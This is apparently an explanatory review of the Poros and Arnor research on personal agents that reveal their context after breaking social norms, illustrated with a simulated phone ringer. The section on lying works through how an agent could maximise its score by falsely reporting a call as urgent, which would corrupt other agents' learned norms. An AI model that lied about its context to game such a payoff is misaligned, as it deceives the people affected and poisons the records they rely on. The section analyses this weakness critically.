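# Poros: agents that explain why they broke a norm (Ajmeri, Guo, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2018)

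## Social norms, personal agents and the Arnor method of 2017

Poros is an approach to building personal agents, programs that each act for one user among other people who have their own expectations. In *Robust Norm Emergence by Revealing and Reasoning about Context*, Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2018) proposed that an agent that breaks a social norm should tell those affected about the circumstances. Their agents then judge the act by what they would have done in the same position. The researchers tested this in a simulation of phones ringing in homes, libraries, meetings and other shared places. Poros agents sanctioned each other less than agents in societies that learned from sanctions alone, and they satisfied their users' goals better. Poros extends Arnor, a method for designing personal agents that the same four researchers had published a year earlier.

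### A phone rings in a meeting

*Arnor* (Ajmeri, Murukannaiah and colleagues, 2017) explains nearly everything through one example, which Poros reuses. Alice is in a meeting with two coworkers, Charlie and Dave, when her friend Bob calls. Ringer, a program on Alice's phone, has to choose between ringing loudly and staying silent.

Alice is Ringer's primary stakeholder because she uses it directly and it acts for her. Bob, Charlie and Dave are secondary stakeholders because the behaviour of Alice's phone affects them, even though they may never touch it. The authors use the term socially intelligent personal agent (SIPA) for software that takes account of both groups while staying loyal to its own user.

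Charlie and Dave expect Alice's phone to stay silent, and that expectation is a norm. The authors represent a norm in four parts, following earlier work by Singh. The subject owes the behaviour to the object. The antecedent is the condition that brings the norm into force (here, being in a meeting), and the consequent is the outcome that satisfies or violates it. Naming both parties makes clear who is accountable to whom, which matters because Alice also owes Bob an answer when he calls and can't satisfy both norms at once.

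If the phone rings, Alice has deviated from the meeting norm, and Charlie may sanction her with a scowl. Sanctions can also be positive, even after a deviation. Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues give the example of a physician who reveals a patient's private data to save the patient's life. Whether Alice gets a scowl or sympathy depends on the context, which covers the place, her relationship to the caller and the urgency of the call. Charlie and Dave can see that they are in a meeting, but not who is calling or why.

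### Learning norms from partners and from punishment

A norm can exist without being written down. Norm emergence is the process by which shared norms arise from agents' interactions, without a central authority. Sen and Airiau modelled it in *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning* (2007) with agents that repeatedly play a simple game against changing partners from the population and learn how to play from the results.

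In *Norm emergence in spatially constrained interactions*, Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau applied the same framework to drivers choosing a side of the road. Two drivers who pick the same side get 4 points each, and two who pick different sides lose 1 each. Although each agent saw only its own encounters, 225 learning agents on a grid settled on a common norm, which was "left" in about half the runs and "right" in the others. The norm emerged faster when agents met only their near neighbours.

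In that game, neither side of the road is better than the other, and no driver ever has a good reason to use the wrong one. Phones in meetings are a harder case because the norm has exceptions, and an agent that detects only a ringing phone and a scowl has little evidence to distinguish an exception from rudeness.

Punishment alone also turns out to be a rather poor teacher, at least in the experiment that Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues (2013), in *Punish and Voice*, ran with human subjects. Groups of four played a public-goods game, in which each player decides every round how much to contribute to the group, here from 0 to 20 tokens. For the middle ten of thirty rounds, the groups got different tools:

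- Some could punish. Each unit of punishment cost the punisher 1 and the punished player 3.
- Some could send a message stating how much one should contribute, with a reason.
- Some could do both.

In the last five of those ten rounds, average contributions were 10.65 with punishment alone, 9.90 with messages alone and 14.46 with both. Players who could only punish did so 5.68 times as often as players who could also send a message. Each condition had only twelve groups, and the test across all three for those rounds gave p = 0.07, so the differences in contributions are suggestive rather than conclusive. The evidence for the difference in how often people punished is much stronger (p = 0.0004). The authors' explanation is that players who received only a fine had to work out the norm by trial and error.

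Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that negative sanctions help to establish norms. That's fair, but the result arguably supports their own proposal more than it supports sanctions, since the added information is what helped. One big difference is that the punisher explains in the experiment, whereas in Poros the agent that broke the norm does.

### Three privacy harms

Ajmeri and colleagues present both Arnor and Poros as work on privacy, in a sense broader than keeping data secret. They find three harms in Alice's ringing phone. The first is intrusion, because a loud ring disturbs people who could reasonably expect to be left alone, including Alice. The second is disapprobation, the nasty looks she gets from the others in the room. The third is an information leak, which happens if she takes the call and Charlie and Dave overhear things about her and Bob. Ajmeri's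 2019 dissertation, *Engineering Multiagent Systems for Ethics Aware and Privacy Respecting Social Computing*, draws on a taxonomy of privacy violations that the legal scholar Daniel Solove made to aid the development of privacy law.

If disapproval such as a scowl counts as a loss of privacy, then a simulation with fewer scowls shows a gain in privacy, even if it doesn't measure whether anyone's secrets were revealed. Readers who think of privacy only as keeping secrets will find less about it in these results than they would expect from the titles.

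Avoiding one harm can also cause another. If an agent explains why the phone rang, Alice may be spared the disapproval, but her coworkers learn something about Bob.

### Arnor's four modelling steps

Arnor is a procedure for designing agents that builds on two older ones, Tropos and *Xipho*. Tropos, a general method for agent software, describes a system through its actors, their goals, their plans and their dependencies on each other. Murukannaiah and Singh (2014) added context to Tropos in *Xipho*, and also used a ringer as their case study. For simplicity, they considered only the phone owner's side and assumed that callers and neighbours would somehow supply the information the agent needed. Developers using Arnor must also model those other people.

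The developer starts by listing the people involved and their goals. Alice wants to be reachable, to let callers know when she isn't, to work without interruption and to avoid annoying people nearby. Bob wants to reach her, or at least to learn that he can't, and so does her mother, Erin. Charlie, Dave and strangers who sit near her in a theatre don't want to be disturbed. The available plans are to set the phone to loud, vibrate or silent. The developer links each plan to the goals it serves, so "loud" is linked to being reachable and "silent" to not disturbing people nearby.

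**Social context.** The next question is where these goals conflict and which circumstances could decide between them. In a meeting or a theatre, being reachable conflicts with not disturbing others. The place, the relationship between caller and owner, and the reason for the call all affect which goal should take priority. Sometimes the goal is clear and the choice is between plans. In a library, for example, either vibrate or silent mode would avoid disturbing people nearby.

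**Social expectations.** Here the developer writes the norms and sanctions in a formal notation. A commitment, marked C, is a norm under which the subject undertakes to bring something about for the object. The one for meetings reads:

`C(phone-user, coworker, place = meeting, ring = silent)`

That is, the phone user owes it to coworkers to keep the phone silent whenever the place is a meeting. The matching sanction, marked S, is:

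`S(phone-user, coworker, place = meeting ∧ ring = loud, feedback = scowl)`

The symbol ∧ means "and". If the user is in a meeting and the phone rings loudly, coworkers scowl at the user. Alice is also committed to answering people who call her, and a loud ring satisfies that commitment, so a call during a meeting puts two commitments in conflict. The developer resolves the conflict by recording a preference for that context, for instance that keeping the phone silent in meetings takes priority over answering a friend.

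**Social experience** here means the collective experience that an agent gives all its stakeholders. The developer looks at how actions satisfy or violate the norms over time and favours the actions that improve that experience. Some norms gain weight in the process and others fade. Someone who answers every call in meetings might eventually be barred from them.

This last step is the vaguest of the four. Ajmeri and colleagues suggest that agents could choose by weighing arguments, such as those from an action's consequences or from popular opinion. They don't give a formula for turning the experiences of Alice, Bob, Charlie and Dave into one decision.

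### Testing Arnor against Xipho

To find out whether the method helps developers, Ajmeri and colleagues recruited 30 students from a graduate computer science course for a six-week study. They divided them into two groups of similar skill, on the basis of a survey, and had everyone build a ringer. One group followed Arnor and the other Xipho, which the authors considered the best existing method for personal agents. (It was also their own: two of the four had written it.)

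| Measure | Arnor | Xipho |
|---|---|---|
| Average development time | 13.27 hours | 17.72 hours |
| Average effort | 61.54 | 96.6 |
| Quality of the models | no significant difference | no significant difference |

The Arnor group finished in about a quarter less time. Effort is the hours of each work session multiplied by the participant's own rating of its difficulty, from 1 to 7, so it partly counts the time saving again. The study reports averages and box plots for time and effort but no significance test, and with 30 participants in total, a few slow programmers could change an average considerably. Arnor may well have made the work quicker, but it doesn't seem to have made the designs better. Model quality, which combines how many of the requirements a student identified with how many of those were right, didn't differ significantly between the groups.

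The authors then ran the students' ringers in a simulated meeting with repeated incoming calls, under four scenarios. The norm of silence stayed in force throughout the first scenario and expired partway through the second. In the third, all but two participants left the room. In the fourth, participants' reactions to loud ringing changed from negative to more neutral.

The differences were small. On average, both groups' programs correctly implemented 80% of the features needed to adapt to such changes, a measure called adaptability coverage. Of the features students implemented, 100% were correct in the Arnor group and 95% in the Xipho group. Compliance with norms was mostly similar, with a slight advantage for Arnor when the norm stayed fixed. The Arnor ringers drew fewer sanctions in three of the four scenarios. In the other, where the participants' reactions changed, the Arnor ringers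 took slightly longer to adapt and drew slightly more sanctions.

The authors planned to judge social experience by compliance and sanctions, but only sanctions changed much. Their conclusion that Arnor gives users a richer social experience therefore rests mainly on sanctions in one kind of app. They acknowledge that they tested only the ringer, in a limited set of scenarios, and that the programs mostly reflect the privacy attitudes of the students who wrote them. Separate data would be needed to capture real users' attitudes.

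### What happens when an agent gives its reasons

Arnor already allows for explanations. In another version of the meeting, Bob has been in a car accident and is calling Alice for help. His agent tells hers that the call is urgent, and her agent lets the phone ring loudly and notifies Charlie and Dave of the situation. Ajmeri and colleagues write, "Presumably, they would not frown at her," but neither of their studies tests this. One simulated scenario keeps everything fixed, and the other three change the norm, the people in the room or their reactions. None varies whether the agent gives a reason. The researchers acknowledge that sharing a rationale could change relationships, for example by increasing trust, but they leave such effects out of the model. In *Engineering Socially Intelligent Personal Agents via Norms*, a short outline of his doctoral research, Ajmeri (2017) listed what contextual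 information an agent should disclose, and how, as an open problem.

In an example from Ajmeri's dissertation, Alice tells the meeting that her call came from a sick friend who needs urgent care. Her coworkers may excuse her. They may also learn that the norm against taking calls in meetings has an exception for emergencies. If so, they could apply that exception when their own phones ring and when they judge other people. In Arnor, a developer has to foresee such an exception and write it in as a preference between two commitments. Nobody could learn from one ringer in one meeting room whether a whole society of agents could work out such exceptions for itself from the reasons its members give each other.

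## How a Poros agent acts, reveals its context and judges others

Poros treats an excused deviation as a sign that the norm has an exception. If Alice's coworkers excuse her for answering an urgent call, "ignore calls in meetings" becomes "ignore calls in meetings unless the call is urgent". If she explains that a friend wanted to chat and they still scowl, the norm continues to apply to that kind of call.

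In *Robust Norm Emergence by Revealing and Reasoning about Context*, Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues ask whether robust social norms emerge more readily when agents reveal their context and reason about the context that others reveal. They also ask whether agents that act on those norms satisfy their users' goals better. They don't define "robust" separately. They answer the first question by measuring social cohesion, the proportion of agents who perceive actions as norm compliant, so in practice a norm counts as robust if few agents object to what the others do.

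### What Poros adds to Arnor

Arnor's norms had four parts, and a circumstance such as being in a meeting went into the antecedent. Poros norms have context as a fifth part:

`⟨subject, object, antecedent, consequent, context⟩`

Besides the place and the relationships, context can include the time, the noise level or what people usually do there, such as reading. The paper never gives a full five-part norm for Ringer, and it isn't obvious which conditions belong in the antecedent and which in the context.

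The bigger change is that after a deviation, a Poros agent tells the others the facts they couldn't observe, and their sanctions depend on what it tells them. In Arnor, sharing a rationale was optional and depended on the user's privacy attitude. Developers also settled conflicts between norms in advance, whereas Poros agents have to settle them from experience.

Every agent starts the simulation with two sets of default norms. The norms based on place are to answer calls at home, at a party and in an emergency room, and to ignore them in a library or a meeting. The norms based on the caller are to answer family, friends and coworkers whether or not the call is urgent, and to answer strangers only when the call is urgent.

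Five places, four relationships and two levels of urgency give 40 kinds of call, and the two sets of norms conflict for 17 of them. Fourteen of those are in libraries and meetings, where the sets conflict for every call except a casual one from a stranger. When its norms conflict, a Poros agent at first picks one at random. It later learns which of the authors' norms should take priority in which context, so "norm emergence" has a fairly narrow meaning here.

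### What an agent records and what it tries to maximise

Each agent keeps a history of its interactions. Each record has the form `⟨c, g, p, N, s⟩`, where c is the context, g the goal, p the plan the agent carried out, N the set of norms that applied and s the sanctions that followed. For Alice's call from her father, c would be an urgent family call in a meeting with coworkers present, g would be to stay reachable and p would be to ring. N would contain the meeting norm and the family norm, and s would contain the reactions of Charlie, Dave and her father.

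The agent uses this history to predict social experience, which was the vaguest part of Arnor. Poros has a definition that a program can compute. Each person affected by an action gets a payoff from it, and social experience is the weighted sum of those payoffs:

`E(a) = w₁u₁(a) + w₂u₂(a) + … + wₙuₙ(a)`

Here uᵢ(a) is the payoff of action a to person i, and wᵢ is the weight the agent gives that person. The weights reflect the user's attitude. A pragmatic user's agent might weight everyone equally, while a selfish user's agent might give other people less weight.

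### The cycle, from one call to the next

A call sets off the following steps:

1. The callee's agent finds the plans that would serve its user's goals. For Ringer, these are to ring or to stay silent.
2. It picks the plan with the best predicted social experience. With a small probability α it picks a plan at random instead, which lets it find out what happens when it does something it would normally avoid.
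3. It carries out the plan, and the other agents observe the action.
4. It reveals context that the others couldn't see. In the simulation, the neighbours (the people near the phone) learn the caller's relationship to the callee and whether the call is urgent. The caller learns where the callee is and how the callee is related to the people nearby.
5. The agents of the caller and the neighbours work out what they would have done in that context.
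6. They sanction the callee accordingly.
7. Every agent records the interaction, including the revealed context and the sanctions.

The caller gets an explanation too because ignoring a call can also break a norm. If Alice's phone stays silent when her father calls, he may forgive her once he learns that she was in a meeting.

The judgement in step 5 can show that agents share a standard, but not that the standard is a good one. An agent whose own policy is to ring for a friend's casual call will excuse others who do the same, and if all agents in a society rang in meetings, none would scowl at another for it.

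### Prediction by linear regression

A Poros agent fits a linear regression model to its interaction history and uses it to choose actions based on stakeholders' sanctions. Linear regression estimates a number by adding up contributions from several factors, with the size of each contribution set to fit past cases. The paper describes this prediction method in one sentence and doesn't list the model's inputs, but the obvious factors for Ringer are the place, the relationship and the urgency.

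Adding up the effects of separate factors can produce an exception to a norm. Suppose being in a meeting lowers the predicted value of ringing, and urgency raises it by more. The phone will then ring in meetings for urgent calls and stay silent for casual ones. Addition alone can't represent a factor that favours ringing in one place and counts against it in another. The model would also need inputs that combine factors, such as "a friend is calling and it's a party".

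An agent that learns this way stores a set of fitted numbers. It behaves as though it followed the rule "ignore calls in meetings unless the call is urgent", but it never stores the rule itself. Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh (2022), in *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms*, call such norms implicit because they exist only in common behaviour. Explicit norms are ones that agents store and reason about, as people do with laws. They classify the 2018 Poros paper as work on implicit norms.

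A Poros agent can therefore report that the call was urgent and came from family, but it can't state the rule that made those facts matter. The other agents have to work that out from what they would have done themselves.

### An urgent family call in a meeting

The simulation assigns fixed payoffs to the callee and the caller:

| Person | Response | Casual call | Urgent call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callee, if family, a friend or a coworker calls | Answer | 0.50 | 1.00 |
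| | Ignore | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| Callee, if a stranger calls | Answer | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| | Ignore | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Caller | Answer | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| | Ignore | −0.50 | −1.00 |

Neighbours have two sets of payoffs. In the set based only on place, each neighbour gets −1.00 when a call is answered in a library or a meeting and 1.00 when it is ignored. In an emergency room, these values are reversed. At home, each neighbour gets 0.67 for an answered call and −0.33 for an ignored one. At a party, each gets −0.33 for an answered call and 0.67 for an ignored one, which is odd because the default norm for parties is to answer.

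Neighbours who reason about revealed context get a payoff that depends on whether the callee did what they would have done. In an emergency room, library or meeting, they get 1.00 if the callee did and −1.00 if not. At home or at a party, they get 0.67 or −0.33.

Take an urgent call from Alice's father while she is in a meeting with one coworker, and give everyone a weight of 1:

| Response and neighbour's view | Callee | Caller | Neighbour | Total |
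|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, neighbour goes by place alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Answer, neighbour accepts the context | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Ignore, neighbour goes by place alone | −0.50 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| Ignore, neighbour would have answered | −0.50 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.50 |

Answering is the better choice in both cases, so with a single neighbour the explanation changes only how the neighbour judges the phone's choice, not what Alice's phone should do. With two coworkers in the room, as in the original example, the explanation can also change the decision. If both judge by place alone and each counts equally, answering totals 0.00 and ignoring totals 0.50, so the phone should stay silent. If both accept the context, answering totals 4.00 and ignoring totals −3.50, so answering is better.

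The neighbour who accepts the context also gets the same payoff from a ringing phone as from a silent one under the place-only payoffs. That seems generous, since the neighbour has still been interrupted and might be expected to get a payoff nearer zero. Only Poros agents use the expectation-based payoffs, which also affects how they compare with other types of agent.

Agents won't necessarily answer only urgent calls. When Alice's friend Bob calls her casually and her one neighbour thinks phones should stay silent for such calls, answering totals 0.00 and ignoring totals 0.50, so her agent ignores the call and the norm holds. But if the neighbour's agent would have answered a friend's casual call, answering totals 2.00 and ignoring totals −1.50, so her agent answers. Either convention can last once agents share it, and the permissive one has the higher total. These totals don't measure whether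 real coworkers would be happier in a room where everyone answers casual calls.

### The privacy cost of explaining

The paper's subtitle includes the phrase "for enhancing privacy", and the paper calls Ringer a privacy-enhancing technology. That description makes sense for two of the three harms the same team described in Arnor, intrusion and disapproval. It fits the third, information leaks, less clearly, because a Poros agent avoids disapproval by disclosing information.

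The abstract describes agents that share "selected elements" of their contexts, and Ajmeri and colleagues think an agent should ideally choose what to reveal according to its user's goals and privacy attitude. In the simulation, however, agents always reveal their contexts. Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, describe Poros as sharing the full context, and they introduce a score for how much private information an agent withholds. The 2018 simulation has no such score, and disclosure doesn't lower any of its payoffs, so an agent that maximises those payoffs has no reason to withhold information.

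Much of what a Poros agent discloses is about the caller rather than its own user. A caller such as Alice's father may not want her coworkers to know this information. When the agent gives the caller an explanation, it reveals where Alice is and what kind of people she's with. The paper recommends adjusting disclosure to the user's own privacy attitude, but that wouldn't by itself protect the father or the coworkers.

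The simulated messages include a relationship, an urgency level or a place, but no medical details. In the paper's example of a call from a sick relative, the agent also reveals the sickness, which is much more personal.

*Robust Norm Emergence by Revealing and Reasoning about Context* acknowledges that naive disclosure could violate a user's privacy, and that a real agent would weigh the privacy it loses by revealing its context against the sanctions it faces by withholding it. The simulated agents always reveal their context, a simplification meant to demonstrate the benefit of doing so.

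The payoffs give a rough sense of that trade-off. In the urgent call with one neighbour, an accepted explanation raises the total from 1.00 to 3.00. A pragmatic agent should therefore explain only if the combined privacy loss for Alice and her father is less than 2.00. The paper gives no way to put a number on that loss. Agents that explain selectively would also give their neighbours less to learn from, and the simulation can't show how much of the benefit would remain.

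Ajmeri et al. suggest that agents decide what to reveal through argumentation, a method in which a program derives arguments from rules and facts, and stronger arguments defeat weaker ones. They cite Kökciyan and Yolum's *Context-Based Reasoning on Privacy in Internet of Things* (2017), whose main example is a workplace surveillance camera. A boss asks the camera for footage of an employee and claims that the employee might be in trouble. The camera does not share footage by default, but one of its rules permits sharing in an emergency, so it asks the boss, the employee's home device and the police whether the employee is missing.

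The camera weights each answer by multiplying its confidence by the camera's trust in the source. The boss reports with a confidence of 0.9 that the employee is missing, but the camera's trust in him is only 0.3, so his report has a weight of 0.27. The camera's trust in the home device and in the police officer is 0.9 each. The camera then follows the strongest argument for or against sharing.

A version of Ringer could use the same default and keep a caller's circumstances private unless it had a strong enough argument for revealing them. The default would need some adaptation because the camera responds to requests, whereas a Poros agent volunteers information to people who may not have asked for it.

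### What happens if an agent lies

The camera discounts reports from sources it doesn't trust. Poros has no equivalent, and neighbours' agents treat whatever context they receive as true.

This lets an agent gain by lying about its context. Suppose Bob calls Alice to chat, and her one coworker would excuse the ringing only if the call were urgent. The payoffs total 0.00 if Alice's agent rings and reports the context honestly, and 0.50 if it stays silent. If it rings and falsely reports that the call is urgent, the coworker's payoff becomes 1.00 and the total rises to 2.00. Lying therefore gives the highest total, and the model has no way to detect it. The coworker's agent also records the call as urgent and later learns from that false record. If many agents did this, a report of urgency would soon be poor evidence that a call was urgent.

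The simulated agents never lie, so the experiments don't run into this problem. Ajmeri and his colleagues suggest deception as a topic for future work, but they mean well-intentioned lies. Bob might say that his son is in hospital when the son is in drug rehab, which protects the family's privacy and perhaps avoids conflict. In the slides for his dissertation defence, *Engineering Multiagent Systems for Ethics and Privacy-Aware Social Computing*, Ajmeri (2018) lists white lies among possible subjects for future dissertations.

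Bob's lie would probably do little damage to learning. The call is still urgent and about family, so his coworkers would likely judge it the same way if they knew the truth. A false claim of urgency is more harmful because it changes their judgement.

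## The 2018 phone-call simulation and what it shows

The evidence for Poros comes from one simulated world of phone calls. *Robust Norm Emergence by Revealing and Reasoning about Context* compares societies of Poros agents with societies of two simpler types of agent. The Poros societies did much better on both social cohesion and social experience. It's harder to tell how much of that improvement comes from giving reasons, because the researchers also changed how they scored the neighbours.

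### Places, circles and agents

The simulated world has several homes, parties and meetings, one library and one emergency room. Every agent belongs to a family, a circle of friends and a circle of coworkers, and anyone outside all three is a stranger. Each home belongs to a family, each party to a circle of friends and each meeting to a circle of coworkers. Agents stay in each place for about 60 steps on average. They are more likely to enter their own family's home than a stranger's, so an agent at home is usually among relatives.

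The researchers used four networks, with either 250 or 1,000 agents and either dense or sparse connections. Circles average 50 members in the dense networks and 10 in the sparse ones. According to the paper, any two agents have only one type of relationship, but the dense networks have too few circles for that. With 250 agents, five families and five groups of coworkers make only 25 combinations, so many pairs must be both relatives and coworkers. The program presumably counted one relationship and ignored the other. This probably matters little, since the results hardly varied between networks.

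The researchers compared three types of agent:

- **Fixed** agents follow the default norms for places and callers, and toss a coin when these conflict.
- **Sanctioning** agents start the same way but record the sanctions they receive. Once they have enough records, they choose actions on the basis of that history. They go on judging other agents by the default norms.
- **Poros** agents also learn from their history, but they reveal their context and judge others by what they would have done themselves.

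Each simulation ran for 3,000 steps. The four hypotheses were that Poros agents would have higher social cohesion and higher social experience than both Fixed agents and Sanctioning agents. The researchers tested the differences with two-tailed paired t-tests, which compare matched measurements.

Ajmeri and colleagues also varied the agents' attitudes. Besides pragmatic and selfish agents, they tested considerate ones, which give their neighbours more weight than themselves. The paper doesn't give the exact weights.

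### Poros agents lead, but considerate societies do badly

For the first 1,000 steps or so, the three types performed alike. The learning agents then began to rely on their histories, and their scores moved to new levels:

| Society | Agent type | Social experience | Social cohesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic, four networks | Fixed | 0.53 to 0.56 | 52.1% to 52.7% |
| | Sanctioning | 1.11 to 1.22 | 61.2% to 63.7% |
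| | Poros | 2.14 to 2.19 | 82.0% to 83.2% |
| Selfish, small dense network | Sanctioning | 1.22 | 63.5% |
| | Poros | 2.13 | 82.0% |
| Considerate, small dense network | Sanctioning | −0.33 | 41.3% |
| | Poros | −0.14 | 48.4% |

Every comparison with Poros gave p < 0.01. The researchers report that selfish and considerate societies behaved similarly in the other three networks, but do not give the figures.

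Selfishness did surprisingly little harm. Selfish Poros agents scored almost the same as pragmatic ones in the same network (2.13 and 2.14), and selfish Sanctioning agents scored higher than their pragmatic counterparts (1.22 and 1.11). The authors say selfish agents score well because they tend to answer all calls, which usually benefits both the caller and the callee.

Considerate agents, by contrast, got worse as they learned. Ajmeri and colleagues think this is because these agents care more about their neighbours than about themselves and therefore ignore calls they should have answered. That would explain the low social experience, since callers and callees both lose out, but not the low cohesion. Agents that put their neighbours first should meet less disapproval from them, yet a smaller share of agents approved of their actions than in the other societies.

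The linear regression may be the cause, though this is only a guess. The place-based payoffs for a neighbour, averaged over the five places, are 0.27 for an ignored call and −0.13 for an answered one. A model that only adds up separate factors could learn that ignoring calls is better for neighbours everywhere. Its agents would then ignore calls in emergency rooms and at home, where neighbours want them to answer.

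The published results for selfish and considerate societies leave out Fixed agents. These agents don't learn, and they toss coins instead of weighing payoffs, so their users' attitudes should have little effect on their behaviour. When Agrawal and colleagues later ran Fixed agents in a similar simulation, cohesion was about 27% in pragmatic, selfish and considerate societies. If the cohesion of Fixed agents also varied little between societies in 2018, considerate Poros agents had lower cohesion (48.4%) than Fixed agents (52.1% in the same network).

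The abstract describes the results as robust across societies of different sizes and characteristics. Poros did rank above Sanctioning agents in every comparison, but its score was far from robust, since a change in attitude alone took it from 2.14 to −0.14.

### How a score can reach 2.19

Ajmeri et al. describe social experience in a pragmatic society as the equally weighted average of the payoffs for everyone involved in a call. But no payoff in their tables is higher than 1.00, so the average can't reach 2.19.

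The scores make sense if each is the sum of the callee's payoff, the caller's payoff and the average neighbour's payoff, which would make the maximum 3.00. Adding every neighbour's payoff separately fits less well. Places in the dense networks should be more crowded, so the extra neighbours would have changed the scores considerably, but dense and sparse networks scored almost the same.

This is mostly a problem of wording and doesn't affect the ranking, but it matters to anyone who wants to interpret the numbers or check them against the payoff tables.

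### The neighbours' payoffs could explain the whole gap

Only Poros societies base neighbours' payoffs on expectations. The other societies base them on place, so a phone that rings in a library always lowers neighbours' payoffs by 1.00.

The paper doesn't calculate how much this difference contributes, but its tables allow a rough estimate. Suppose agents answer every call, everyone expects them to, and calls come equally often in all five kinds of place. The average neighbour payoff is then −0.13 under the place-based table and 0.87 under the Poros table, a difference of 1.00 for identical behaviour. In the pragmatic and selfish societies, the reported gap between Sanctioning and Poros agents was 0.91 to 1.03.

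So the scoring alone could produce a gap of the reported size. But it may not have, because Sanctioning agents may have answered fewer calls than Poros agents, and some Poros neighbours still objected to what they saw.

A second calculation gives the highest average score possible under the place-based payoffs, regardless of what Sanctioning agents actually did. If half the calls were urgent and family, friends, coworkers and strangers called equally often, an agent that made the best choice for every call would average 1.39. If every call were urgent and came from someone the callee knew, the maximum would be 1.87. Under either set of assumptions, Sanctioning agents couldn't have reached the Poros scores of 2.14 to 2.19, whatever they learned.

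These ceilings are only approximate. With the same even mix of calls, Fixed agents would score 1.16, about twice what the paper reports, so the actual simulation must have differed in some way. More calls in homes and emergency rooms would raise the ceiling, but they would also raise the predicted score for Fixed agents, which is already too high.

Cohesion isn't a clean comparison either, even though it doesn't use the payoff tables directly, because the two types of agent judge others by different standards. A Sanctioning agent that has learned to ring in meetings still disapproves when others do it, because it judges them by the default norms, whereas a Poros agent in the same position would excuse them. If Sanctioning agents judged others by their own current behaviour, many of their objections might disappear even without explanations.

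Poros therefore differs from the Sanctioning baseline in at least three ways: neighbours receive more information, judge by a different standard and get different payoffs. No run changes only the information. The most useful missing comparison is probably with a society whose agents judge and score as Poros agents do but keep their contexts private. Comparing that society with the Poros one would give a much better estimate of what revealing context achieves.

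### Whether the library stayed quiet

The paper does not list the norms that emerged in the simulation. The payoffs suggest that the Poros agents may have learned to answer every call, even non-urgent ones during meetings.

When Bob calls Alice to chat, an expected answer totals 2.00 and an agreed silence 0.50, and the figures are the same in a library. The neighbours are equally satisfied whether or not she answers, so the caller's and callee's interests determine which total is higher. The same is true of every other type of call in the simulation. For a stranger's casual call in a library, for example, an expected answer totals 1.50 and an agreed silence 0.75.

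With the even mix of calls used above, two simple rules would give these scores if everyone followed them:

| Rule | Place-based payoffs | Poros payoffs, when everyone expects the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Answer every call | 1.24 | 2.24 |
| Ignore casual calls in libraries and meetings, and answer all others | 1.38 | 1.98 |

Answering every call ranks higher under the Poros payoffs, while keeping libraries and meetings quiet except in emergencies ranks higher under the place-based payoffs. These rankings hold however many calls are urgent, as long as some casual calls occur in libraries or meetings.

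Agents don't necessarily find the rule with the highest total. They start with norms that favour silence in libraries and meetings, and an agent that alone breaks a shared convention may face objections. But their default norms conflict for nearly every call in those places, so they begin by answering about half of those calls at random, which gives the permissive rule many chances to spread.

The selfish society provides some indirect evidence that it did. Ajmeri and colleagues report that selfish agents tended to answer all calls. In the same network, the selfish and pragmatic Poros societies had the same cohesion (82.0%) and nearly the same social experience. The simplest explanation is that pragmatic agents were also answering most calls. In a later simulation with the same neighbour payoffs, Agrawal and colleagues found that "always ring" was the only norm to emerge among pragmatic agents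 that explained their actions.

Cohesion can't settle the question, because it would be just as high in a library where everyone accepts ringing phones as in a silent one. Researchers more often measure emergence by behaviour. *Norm emergence in multiagent systems*, a survey by Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2019), reports that many studies count a norm as having emerged when a large percentage of agents adopt it or choose the same action. A table of how often Poros agents answered each of the 40 kinds of call would have shown whether they learned exceptions to the quiet norms or abandoned them.

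### Luck is an unlikely explanation

The paper doesn't report the number of runs, the variation between them or which observations the paired t-tests pair. Ajmeri's dissertation, which has a chapter on the experiment, doesn't include these details either. The p-values are hard to interpret without them. Researchers can also make almost any difference in a simulation statistically significant by running the simulation enough times, so the size of a difference usually matters more than its p-value.

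The differences in the 2018 simulation are large, and scores varied very little in a similar simulation by Agrawal and colleagues, where the standard deviations for social experience were 0.01 to 0.02 over eight runs. The 2018 ranking is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. The payoffs and the choice of baselines are much better reasons for doubt.

### The authors' own limits, and the case for their payoffs

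Ajmeri and his colleagues discuss four threats to their conclusions and think their experiments reduce two of them. They tested three attitudes because users don't all value outcomes in the same way. They also varied the size and density of the networks because results from a small society might not hold in a larger one.

The two remaining threats are more serious. The first is that all the results come from simulation. The authors acknowledge that it's difficult to test such agents with real users across many contexts, or to find out reliably what those users prefer. The second is the privacy risk of always revealing context. The authors don't discuss the change in neighbour payoffs as a threat.

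In his dissertation, Ajmeri adds that maximising social experience "may not translate to fairness". Total social experience can rise even when one person loses. For example, a coworker gets −1.00 when Alice answers her father's urgent call.

There is a reasonable case for giving Poros neighbours different payoffs, because people often mind an interruption less when they know the reason for it. In the paper's example, a man hesitantly takes a call from his heavily pregnant wife during a lab meeting, and his coworkers would generally respond with positive comments. If an explanation changes how people feel about a ringing phone, a model with the same payoffs with and without one would miss the main benefit of explaining. On this view, the higher payoffs are part of Poros's benefit to people, and it would be wrong to remove them from the comparison.

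That argument supports a smaller loss for a neighbour who accepts the reason, but not necessarily a payoff as high as 1.00. The authors assume the size of the benefit rather than basing it on measurements of how people react.

A more cautious assumption, that neighbours get 0 when they accept a call in a library, a meeting or a party, would reduce the lead but might not remove it. Those are the three places where the place-based table gives neighbours a negative payoff for ringing. A society that answered every call would then score about 0.47 more than it would under the place-based payoffs, compared with 1.00 more under the Poros payoffs. Answering a friend's casual call in a library would total 1.00 if the neighbours accepted it, compared with 0.50 for an agreed silence, so the norm of keeping quiet there would still be at risk.

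## From shared context to explicit reasons and values, 2019 to 2026

In his 2019 dissertation, Ajmeri addressed the fairness problem he saw in Poros with Yumbo, a method for choosing actions that takes account of the largest loss as well as the total. Yumbo's agents don't explain themselves. Work on explanations resumed in 2022 with agents that can state the rules behind their choices.

### Yumbo and Elessar

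Yumbo's example is a location-sharing app. Frank, a student, is out with his uncle Harold, who cares a lot about privacy. Frank enjoys posting where he is, and he has promised his mother, Grace, to keep her informed when he's away from home. The app can share his location with everyone, with common friends or only with Grace.

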